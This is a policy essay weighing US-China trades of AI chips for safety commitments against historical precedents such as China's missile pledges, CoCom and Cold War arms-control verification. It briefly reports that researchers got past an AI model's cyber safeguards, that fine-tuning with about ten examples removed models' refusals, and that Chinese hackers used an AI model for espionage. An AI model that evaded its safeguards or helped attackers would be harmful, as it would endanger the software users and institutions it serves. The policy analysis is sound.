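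The state aerospace industry that earned money from these launches also made missiles. China's Long March rockets were developed from its intercontinental missiles, and China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold the launches, was among the companies that Washington sanctioned for missile sales. Refusing a satellite licence therefore hurt the organisations whose behaviour the United States wanted to change.

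### Three pledges, 1991 to 2004

In June 1991 the Bush administration imposed sanctions on China Great Wall and another state company for sending technology for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile, to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked most satellite exports and sales of high-speed computers. In November China said it intended to abide by the Missile Technology Control Regime. In February 1992 it promised to follow the regime's guidelines once the sanctions ended, and Bush lifted them on 23 March.

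Eight months later China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015). Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before Bush decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, though it came after that decision and looked like retaliation.

In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese aerospace organisations. It cited only transfers of M-11 missile equipment to Pakistan, because it had not determined that complete missiles had arrived there. American satellite makers lobbied hard to keep access to Chinese launches. In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites from the sanctions, which allowed three satellite exports before China had made any new promises.

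In a joint statement on 4 October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Without the word "inherently", an exporter could have claimed that the M-11 was below the limit by quoting its range with a heavy warhead, because a missile flies further with a lighter one. The United States lifted the sanctions on 1 November, and in March 1995 it agreed that China could launch up to 11 more satellites into high orbit.

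In March 1998 a National Security Council official proposed a bigger trade. If China put effective controls on missile exports, it would get more launches, a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen restrictions on satellites, and American support for joining the MTCR. At the summit that June, China refused to join and said only that it was studying the idea.

On 21 November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish a list of controlled goods. The Clinton administration then determined, after eight years, that China had sent Pakistan complete M-11 missiles, and it waived the sanctions this finding required. It also agreed to resume processing satellite licences, without promising to approve any.

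The new arrangement lasted less than a year. In early 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. That September the George W. Bush administration sanctioned China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. The sanctions stopped satellite exports to all of China because American law defined their target very broadly. Beijing published the promised control list in August 2002, while the sanctions were still in force and two months before a presidential summit.

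China applied to join the MTCR in 2004. Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* reports that the 34 members, meeting in Seoul that October, decided against admitting China because it allegedly failed to meet their standards. They did not take up the question at their next meeting, in Madrid, according to an article that China Digital Times quotes. In April 2026 NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed the application as under review.

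### Which transfers stopped

China stopped selling complete missile systems and tightened its export controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. But Chinese companies kept supplying parts, materials and expertise. They helped Pakistan move towards serial production of its own solid-fuel missiles, and American intelligence was still reporting missile-related supplies to Pakistan in 2011. Kan records that the United States sanctioned one Chinese trader, Karl Lee, or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile sales to Iran. It is unclear how much the pledges improved security, because a country that can build missiles may be more dangerous than one that has bought 34 of them.

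The wording of the pledges caused repeated disputes. In 1996 the State Department said China had committed to both the guidelines and the annex of the MTCR. In 2000 a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines. Without the annex, China could decide for itself which goods its pledge covered.

China also honoured missile contracts signed before its November 2000 pledge, as if the pledge did not apply to them. It defended a sale of nuclear reactors to Pakistan in a similar way, according to the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* Beijing pointed out that it had announced the plan three weeks before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules would have forbidden the sale. Chinese officials also complained that American arms sales to Taiwan were a kind of proliferation.

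Another dispute was over who was responsible for the transfers. American intelligence officials told Congress that Beijing condoned some and did not know about others. The United States usually sanctioned companies rather than the government, so Beijing could keep the benefits of its pledges while companies broke them.

Both Mallaby and McGuire can find support in this history. China made its pledges of 1992, 1994 and 2000 in exchange for relief from sanctions. But it published its control list while sanctions were in force, and by 2006 sanctioned companies were seeking American training in complying with export rules. One of them, the arms maker Norinco, tried to sell weapons to Libya in 2011 despite a United Nations embargo.

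### The backlash against satellite exports

On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket exploded after lift-off and destroyed a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted outsiders to review China's explanation, so Loral formed a committee of engineers from several companies, including its competitor Hughes. The committee sent Chinese officials a draft report before the US government had approved it. Loral said that a badly soldered joint was at fault and that the company had revealed no significant technology, but a classified Pentagon report concluded that Loral and Hughes had helped make China's nuclear missiles more reliable.

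The New York Times revealed the criminal investigation in April 1998, three weeks after the National Security Council official proposed the bigger trade. That year, Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the stricter State Department. Lockheed Martin, Loral, and Hughes (jointly with Boeing) later agreed to civil settlements totaling $65 million. Kan found that no president had issued another satellite waiver for China after February 1998.

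People still disagree about how much the launches helped China's missiles. The American commander in the Pacific thought they had brought only incremental improvements, while a former defence official argued that every satellite transfer had helped China perfect its military rockets. Either way, the scandal left Washington with little to offer. By 2000 Clinton could promise only to review licence applications. Congress relaxed satellite controls for other countries in legislation for 2013 but kept the ban on transfers to China.

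### How far the comparison holds

A limit on AI training would be much harder to check than China's missile export pledges. An exported missile has to leave the country, which gives spies and satellites a chance to see it, while a training run can take place entirely inside a data centre. Even with missiles, the United States took eight years to reach a finding on the M-11s, partly because a finding would trigger sanctions, which the law made heavier for complete missiles than for parts.

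A restriction on open weights would be easier to verify, because anyone can download published weights and a breach would often become public within hours. McGuire's claim that nobody could verify any agreement is too strong for this part of Mallaby's pact, although a company could still publish through a front or blame a leak.

Satellites were also a safer concession than chips. Washington approved satellite exports case by case, so it could deny China future launches by refusing an export. China's engineers kept what they had learned from earlier launches, but a delivered chip gives its owner computing power every day for years, though it becomes less important over time. If world output of AI computing power keeps growing 2.5 times a year, a batch equal to 1 per cent of this year's output will equal 0.16 per cent of output two years from now.

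The largest difference is in what China would have to give up. The missile pledges limited what it sold to others but did not restrict its own missile forces. A promise to withhold dangerous weights is similar, because Chinese laboratories could still build the models and use them at home. The missile precedent therefore gives some hope for such a promise, but little support for a cap on training, which would limit China's own development. McGuire expects Beijing to treat any such limit as arms control.

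### How a staged exchange could work

A staged exchange would reduce the risk of giving China chips in return for promises it does not keep. Washington would release chips in small quantities, each after China had taken a step that others could check. The schedule below is hypothetical, with quantities in H100-equivalents.

| Period | China's step | Check | Chips released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Laboratories run agreed hacking and biology tests before each release | Foreign institutes repeat the tests on released models | 50,000, rented outside China |
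| Months 7–12 | Beijing bans publication of weights that score above a set level | Monitors test newly published weights | 100,000 more, rented |
| Year 2 | Outside testers examine unpublished models | Testers report to both governments | 10,000 a month, delivered |
| Year 3 | Laboratories declare large data centres | Inspectors visit them | 25,000 a month, delivered |

Renting comes first because an operator can switch off rented chips. By the end of the third year, China would have received 420,000 chips, about a fifth of its stock at the end of 2025. The number of chips at risk at any time is the monthly delivery multiplied by the number of months Washington takes to act on a breach. At 25,000 chips a month, if a breach took six months to establish, China would receive 150,000 chips in that time, enough for at least one frontier training run. If it took eight years, as the finding on the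 M-11s did, China could receive 2.4 million.

The schedule should therefore withhold each month's chips until both governments have certified the previous month's step. In the 1990s, satellite exports could continue until American officials formally found a violation, which gave them a reason to delay the finding. Withholding chips by default would expose China to a different abuse, since an American official could hold up a shipment over a trivial complaint.

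The two governments would also have to agree in advance on what the promise covers, or they would repeat the argument over the MTCR annex. Defining the coverage is difficult for AI. Mallaby told The Wire China that Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, had objected to the nuclear comparison because a weapon looks different from a civilian reactor, while the same AI model can serve harmless and harmful purposes. A laboratory could publish a model that scored just below the limit and leave others to train it further. It could also argue that the ban did not apply to a model it had announced before the agreement, as China did with its missile contracts and reactors. The agreement would need a list of tests, a date after which every release counts, and a rule that makes Beijing responsible for its companies' compliance.

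Even a well-drafted schedule might offer China too little. Beijing has already rejected H200s that came with no safety conditions, partly because Washington could cut off the supply. Chatham House reports that chip smuggling through third countries appears to be growing, and a company that can buy smuggled chips has less need of licensed ones that come with inspections. The offer will also lose value if Huawei releases a chip as powerful as the H200 in late 2027, as planned.

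Given what happened to the satellite trade after 1998, China would have good reason to ask for protection against the United States changing its mind. Congress could approve the whole schedule in advance, though the defence bill it is now considering would move policy in the opposite direction. Or the United States could ship the full quota to a neutral country at the start and let a custodian there release it. The United States could then no longer cancel the deal on its own, but the chips would age in storage, and both governments would have to accept the custodian's judgement on whether China had kept its commitments.

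## Safety institutions and model access that leave China out

Any trade of chips for safety would need testers whose results both governments accept. The government institutes that test frontier models cooperate in a network without China, and Anthropic has refused a Chinese request for access to its best model for finding software flaws. Critics say such exclusion weakens norm-setting because a government has little reason to follow rules it did not help write. Defenders can answer that developers will copy good tests and thresholds no matter who wrote them. Both sides can find support in what Chinese regulators and laboratories have done since 2023.

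### Which forums include China

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, two weeks after Washington had tightened its chip controls. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the signatories acknowledged that misuse of AI or loss of control over it could do catastrophic harm. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the safety pledges for companies.

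In November 2024 the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with eight other countries and the European Union. The institutes, mostly government offices that test advanced models, use the network to compare methods and run joint exercises. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the institutes' work has narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems act as their developers intend. China set up a counterpart in 2025 but remains outside the network.

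| Forum | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Acknowledges severe risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Plans for common risk thresholds |
| Network of institutes, November 2024 | Founder | Not a member | Joint work on testing |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
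| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Not a member | Founder | Access to AI for developing countries |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing and incident alerts |

As the table shows, the United States has also stayed out of agreements, including one that China signed. At the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier models, did not. The American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, accepting a norm that their government has not.

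### Project Glasswing and the Chinese request for Mythos

Denying a country access to an AI model can leave its software less secure, while excluding it from a forum reduces its influence somewhat. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, but no Chinese organisation. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists fourteen of these countries, all friendly to the United States.

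A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to its Mythos model at a closed meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. The Carnegie Endowment hosted the meeting as an unofficial dialogue between experts, the kind of setting where Americans and Chinese are supposed to exchange ideas about AI safety. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, relaying the New York Times, reports that the request alarmed National Security Council officials. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

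The security case for refusing is strong. Attackers can use the same scans as defenders to find flaws, and Chinese state hackers had already used a weaker Anthropic model for espionage. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes a later case in which a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Even an honest Chinese partner would be a problem, because a 2021 regulation requires companies in China to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. The Chinese state could learn of a flaw before anyone had fixed it.

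Critics of exclusion can reply that the two countries run much of the same software. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), a study of China's rules on disclosing software flaws, describes Chinese researchers as significant contributors to the international community that finds flaws in other people's code. Western users benefit from that work. An attacker who breaks into a poorly defended Chinese server can also use it to attack a hospital in Europe.

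How much leaving China out weakens defence depends on the software. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents the programme as a way to help the maintainers of widely used open-source projects. When they fix a flaw in Linux, anyone in China can install the fix. The programme does much less for Chinese companies' own products, many of which are used abroad. Anthropic could scan such a product and send the manufacturer the results without handing over the model, although the manufacturer might then have to report the flaws to its government.

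Chinese reactions to Mythos were what critics of exclusion would predict. In June, the Chinese security company 360 said it had developed tools to match Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026) reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou sells security products and gains from such fears. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing threat to Chinese infrastructure. But access through Glasswing probably would not have made China less interested in building its own model.

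### The export order of June 2026

Washington then briefly cut off its allies too. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a new model with strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which lets officials impose a licence requirement on a single exporter without publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

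The department had used such letters before, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the government had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

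Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese developer.

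The news site Semafor reported that the White House also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* notes that the White House had not confirmed this and that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, spoke publicly only of the safeguards. Since Anthropic did not offer its models in China, the order mainly hurt customers in the United States and allied countries.

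The government reversed the order within three weeks. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned first to approved American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for other partners, including foreign ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

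The episode weakened any offer the United States might make to give other countries access to the best models in return for following American safety rules. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that Washington might switch off overnight. A government that shares this worry has reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, whatever norms its own safety institute supports.

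The dispute also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to start drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The draft scores how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a weapon, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic invited other developers to join and hoped the work could offer a template for global coordination. Moonshot could apply the published scale to its own models without joining any group.

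### What China built meanwhile

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip controls. The initiative stresses national sovereignty and treats AI as a public good that the United Nations should help spread. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Fudan University.

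On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO, and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes.

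A council will make WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. In August WAICO was still settling its leadership. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, but the organisation is independent of the United Nations, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says WAICO aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

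In practice, WAICO's priorities are training, technical cooperation and matching countries that need AI with companies that supply it. None of these priorities concerns testing frontier models. China is also the only member that builds such models at scale, so WAICO could not bring rival developers together even if it wrote safety rules. WAICO gives China an audience, and SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese standards.

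China's domestic rules deal more directly with frontier risks. A service open to the public must pass a government security review and register before launch. In September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a new version of its non-binding AI governance framework. The new version focuses on autonomous agents and robots and lists loss of control as a core risk.

Some Chinese developers have gone further, at least on paper. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that resemble the Seoul pledges. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards, and "red lines", which a model should never cross. American laboratories' frameworks are similar. The norm seems to have spread to China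 although China is not a member of the network.

### How far the two countries' norms overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to measure this overlap. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and read each in its original language. They took 430 passages from these documents and sorted them by the risk or policy each discussed. They then rated the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

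| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, lack of transparency to users | Using AI for safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, unexplainable models | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability, controls on inputs, pilot schemes |

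Agreement is greatest on the policies that demand the least. A safety regime would depend on developers disclosing information and assessing risks, and both policies are in the bottom row. Even where agreement is rated moderate, there are large differences. A benchmark from a Chinese government think tank included hazardous chemicals, but grouped them with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce. American officials wanted to know whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search does. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing crude questions and still give a chemist useful help with a weapon.

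The study has weaknesses as a guide to the present. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed independently. Similar documents don't prove that one country learned from the other, because both governments have their own reasons to want reliable AI. However, a paper by the Chinese company Tencent cited American model evaluations, which is some direct evidence of borrowing.

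Chinese and Western scientists have stayed in contact even where their governments have not. At a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, researchers from both sides agreed that no AI system should copy itself without approval or deceive its regulators. A Chinese expert also served on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence and first came out in January 2025. These exchanges can spread ideas, but the participants cannot commit companies to anything.

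Chinese laboratories still do less on safety than they have promised. According to counts by Anthropic and Concordia, at least half of the leading laboratories had published no recent safety results. Worldwide, the number of developers with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

A laboratory outside the network can copy a published threshold, but not the tests that the institutes keep secret to avoid helping attackers. Excluding China is therefore likely to weaken norms most in biology and cyberattack, where the security reasons for excluding it are also strongest. Methods for detecting whether a model deceives its operators are less useful to attackers, so the network could share them with China's counterpart institute at little security risk.

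### Why open-weight models make norms porous

Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download, and a norm among Western laboratories cannot withdraw them. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of Brookings warns of "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the least restrictive model in either country. He proposes voluntary guidelines that both countries would follow and a limited exchange of information about attempted misuse. The exchange could work against criminal gangs, but it would be awkward when the attackers worked for one of the two governments.

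The British and American institutes' tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 show how much would depend on where such guidelines set the threshold. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. It never gained full control of the program, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But it once completed the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

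If both countries' laboratories had promised to withhold the weights of any model that could take full control in the browser test, Moonshot could have published Kimi K3 without breaking its promise. A promise covering any model that completed the network attack even once would have required Moonshot to withhold the weights. The institutes ran the closed models with their safeguards turned off, so the results compare the models' capabilities. An ordinary customer of an American laboratory would get less help from its models than the institutes did.

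Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection once its weights are public. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They did the same to a closed model through OpenAI's customization service. But OpenAI can inspect what customers train and cut them off, while nobody supervises a model on a private computer. A Chinese promise to add safeguards would therefore offer much less protection than a promise not to publish the weights.

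Gomes opposes simply restricting open weights. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and many lack the advanced chips to run one. Their main alternative to depending on a foreign cloud company is to download a small model. Users who lose a legal source of models may turn to an unmonitored one. Gomes would instead build safeguards into the hardware that runs the models and create an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

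WAICO has promised its members that it will support open-source AI, which makes it harder for Beijing to accept a norm against publishing model weights. If China then agreed with Washington to withhold its best models, many of those members would see two rich countries denying them access.

Norms without China can still give defenders time. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them, and hospitals and small companies often install fixes late.

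### What the chip controls caused

Chip controls explain only part of China's absence. They did not stop China from signing the Bletchley Declaration or from co-sponsoring an American resolution on AI at the United Nations a few months later. The network of AI safety institutes launched in 2024 consists mostly of American allies, and China's absence from it reflects alliance politics at least as much as any dispute over chips. But the American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so Chinese officials had some reason to see the institute and the controls as one policy.

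Fear of espionage is enough to explain why a Chinese think tank was refused access to Mythos. The National Security Council would have objected to giving the think tank a tool for breaking into computers even if the United States had never restricted chip exports. Werbach expects that neither government will give up its own ability to carry out such attacks. Washington's dislike of global rules is a separate cause, and it kept the United States out of the 2025 Paris statement, which China was willing to sign.

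The controls gave Beijing a better argument for building its own institutions. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* sets out the Chinese view that the world can follow either an open, inclusive path through WAICO or an American one based on export controls. Chen made a similar complaint in the article that named Mythos. But China had wanted a larger role in writing international rules for years, and Xi announced his 2023 initiative one day after the new chip rule, so drafting almost certainly began before the rule was issued.

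The chip controls may do their greatest damage to norms indirectly, by encouraging Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, the practice that most undermines a safety norm. A laboratory with too few chips to serve customers around the world can still win users by publishing weights and letting others supply the computing power. The chip shortage may not contribute to the decision, however, since Chinese developers have other motives, including prestige and influence over technical standards, and Meta published weights in the United States without one.

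## The Western technology embargo and arms control with the Soviet Union

China and the United States have not yet agreed on any limit that each can verify. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such limits in 1972, while the United States and its allies were refusing to sell the Soviet bloc much of their best technology. The embargo continued for two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. This is the clearest case of rivals combining technology controls with verified limits. It is a weaker precedent for AI because the treaties limited missiles, which the Soviet Union could build without Western goods.

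### How the embargo worked

The allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris from January 1950 until March 1994. It was a supplier group directed against the Communist states, including China, whereas the Australia Group works alongside a treaty that nearly every country has joined. CoCom had no treaty behind it and could not punish members. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, its founders probably never put their agreement in writing.

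CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three grades. They could sell the most sensitive goods only with CoCom's permission, and a second group only in limited quantities. They could sell the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. The number of embargoed items reached 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

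A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception through its government. CoCom delegates considered these requests every week, and any member could block a sale by objecting. They approved nearly all of them, rejecting 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States had objected in 30 of the 31 cases rejected in 1977. American companies nevertheless made about half of all requests. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

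This leniency ended when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. According to the National Academies, the United States then persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions for the Soviet Union on goods under the general embargo. The invasion also led President Carter to shelve SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that he had signed six months earlier. The embargo and arms control could coexist, but a crisis elsewhere damaged cooperation on both trade and arms control.

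### American inspectors for American computers

Computers accounted for more than half the value of approved exceptions to the embargo in every year from 1974 to 1977. Soviet planners needed them badly. *Safeguarding Détente* (Daniels, 2022) cites CIA estimates that the Soviet Union made 800 computers in 1970, while American companies made 16,000. But a powerful computer could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes, so from 1971 the US government attached what it called safeguards to the largest sales. The buyer promised to use the machine only for civilian work, and the supplier's staff and American officials could inspect it in the Soviet Union.

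The main sales under this system were for a particle accelerator at Serpukhov, the Kama truck factory, the booking systems of the tourist agency Intourist and the airline Aeroflot, and a United Nations weather network. Moscow refused to let international inspectors into its nuclear plants until 1986, but it accepted inspectors for computers because it wanted the machines and could not get equally good ones elsewhere.

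The inspections are the most encouraging part of CoCom's history for AI, because the export controls made them possible. Washington could make inspections a condition of each licence, and American officials could try the same with Blackwell chips. However, they would have less leverage than in 1971. The Soviet Union's main computer project copied the IBM 360 and never caught up, whereas Huawei already offers China a weaker but usable substitute for Nvidia's chips, and Beijing has turned away H200s even though their sale did not require inspections. The Soviet-era safeguards also covered only imported machines, not the computers that the Soviet Union built itself.

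Daniels finds that American and Soviet officials discussed computer sales at nearly every summit and working meeting of the 1970s, and American presidents used the sales as both reward and punishment. In July 1978 Carter refused to license a Sperry-Univac computer for the Soviet news agency Tass, but he reversed the decision the following April. Negotiations on SALT II continued during the dispute, even though the same leaders were dealing with both, and Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979.

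### What the treaties limited and how each side checked

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, leaving the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country.

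Neither SALT I nor the ABM Treaty allowed either country to send inspectors into the other. Each side relied on "national technical means", mainly satellite photographs, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the agreements limited. A joint commission handled complaints. This worked because a missile silo is large, stays in one place and takes many months to build. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty did not permit, and six years later Moscow admitted the violation. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not try to limit that number.

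The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors then visited the bases to check the lists. They watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice for 13 years. American inspectors also lived outside a factory at Votkinsk, because it made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. Soviet inspectors had an equivalent post at a factory in Utah.

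By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, and the Soviets had destroyed more than twice as many as the Americans.

A complete ban on a missile is easier to verify than a limit, because finding even one missile proves a violation. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for a February 1988 meeting records Secretary of State George Shultz telling the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that verification would be much harder in the next treaty, which would reduce long-range weapons without abolishing them. A cap on AI training would have the same difficulty, since the United States and China would both keep millions of chips for permitted work.

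The memorandum also shows the Soviet Union being more willing than the United States, the more open society, to accept inspection. Gorbachev offered access to ships and submarines to verify a limit on sea-launched cruise missiles. When Shultz answered that on-site inspection gave the Americans problems, Gorbachev replied, "now you are afraid of verification". Shultz explained that the US Navy did not like people "tramping around inside nuclear submarines", and Gorbachev said that his own navy was enthusiastic about it. American AI laboratories, which guard their methods from each other, might object to inspection much as the US Navy did.

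### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair and the INF Treaty

In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that CoCom had embargoed. Toshiba made the machines, Kongsberg supplied their computers and software, and a large Japanese trading house brokered the deal. Soviet shipyards used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* gives two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of a firm involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported the sale to CoCom. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become harder to hear.

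The affair became a public scandal in 1987. The Pentagon estimated that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion. A bill in Congress would have barred all Toshiba imports for at least two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

Negotiations on the INF Treaty were nearing their end in the same months. Ronald Reagan had first proposed eliminating the missiles in November 1981, he recalled in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). Gorbachev had for some time insisted on linking a treaty to limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme, but he dropped that demand in February 1987, according to History.com's *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons treaty*. On 14 September the American negotiator presented a draft treaty with a protocol on inspections.

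On 18 September 1987, the White House issued two statements, both now held by the Reagan Library. In one, it complained that Toshiba and Kongsberg had helped to quiet Soviet submarines and called on the allies to tighten their export controls. In the other, it announced that Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had agreed in principle on the INF Treaty. The second statement also covers nuclear testing, regional conflicts and human rights, but does not mention export controls.

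The private conversation between Shultz and Gorbachev in February 1988 is better evidence than joint statements, because governments often leave quarrels out of those. The two men argued at length about inspectors, cruise missiles and missile defence, and export controls did not come up in that part of their talk. The two governments discussed trade separately. The Reagan Library's *Results of the Joint U.S.-USSR Commercial Commission Meetings* (1988) records that a commission dating from 1972 met that April, on instructions from the leaders of both countries, to propose ways of expanding trade.

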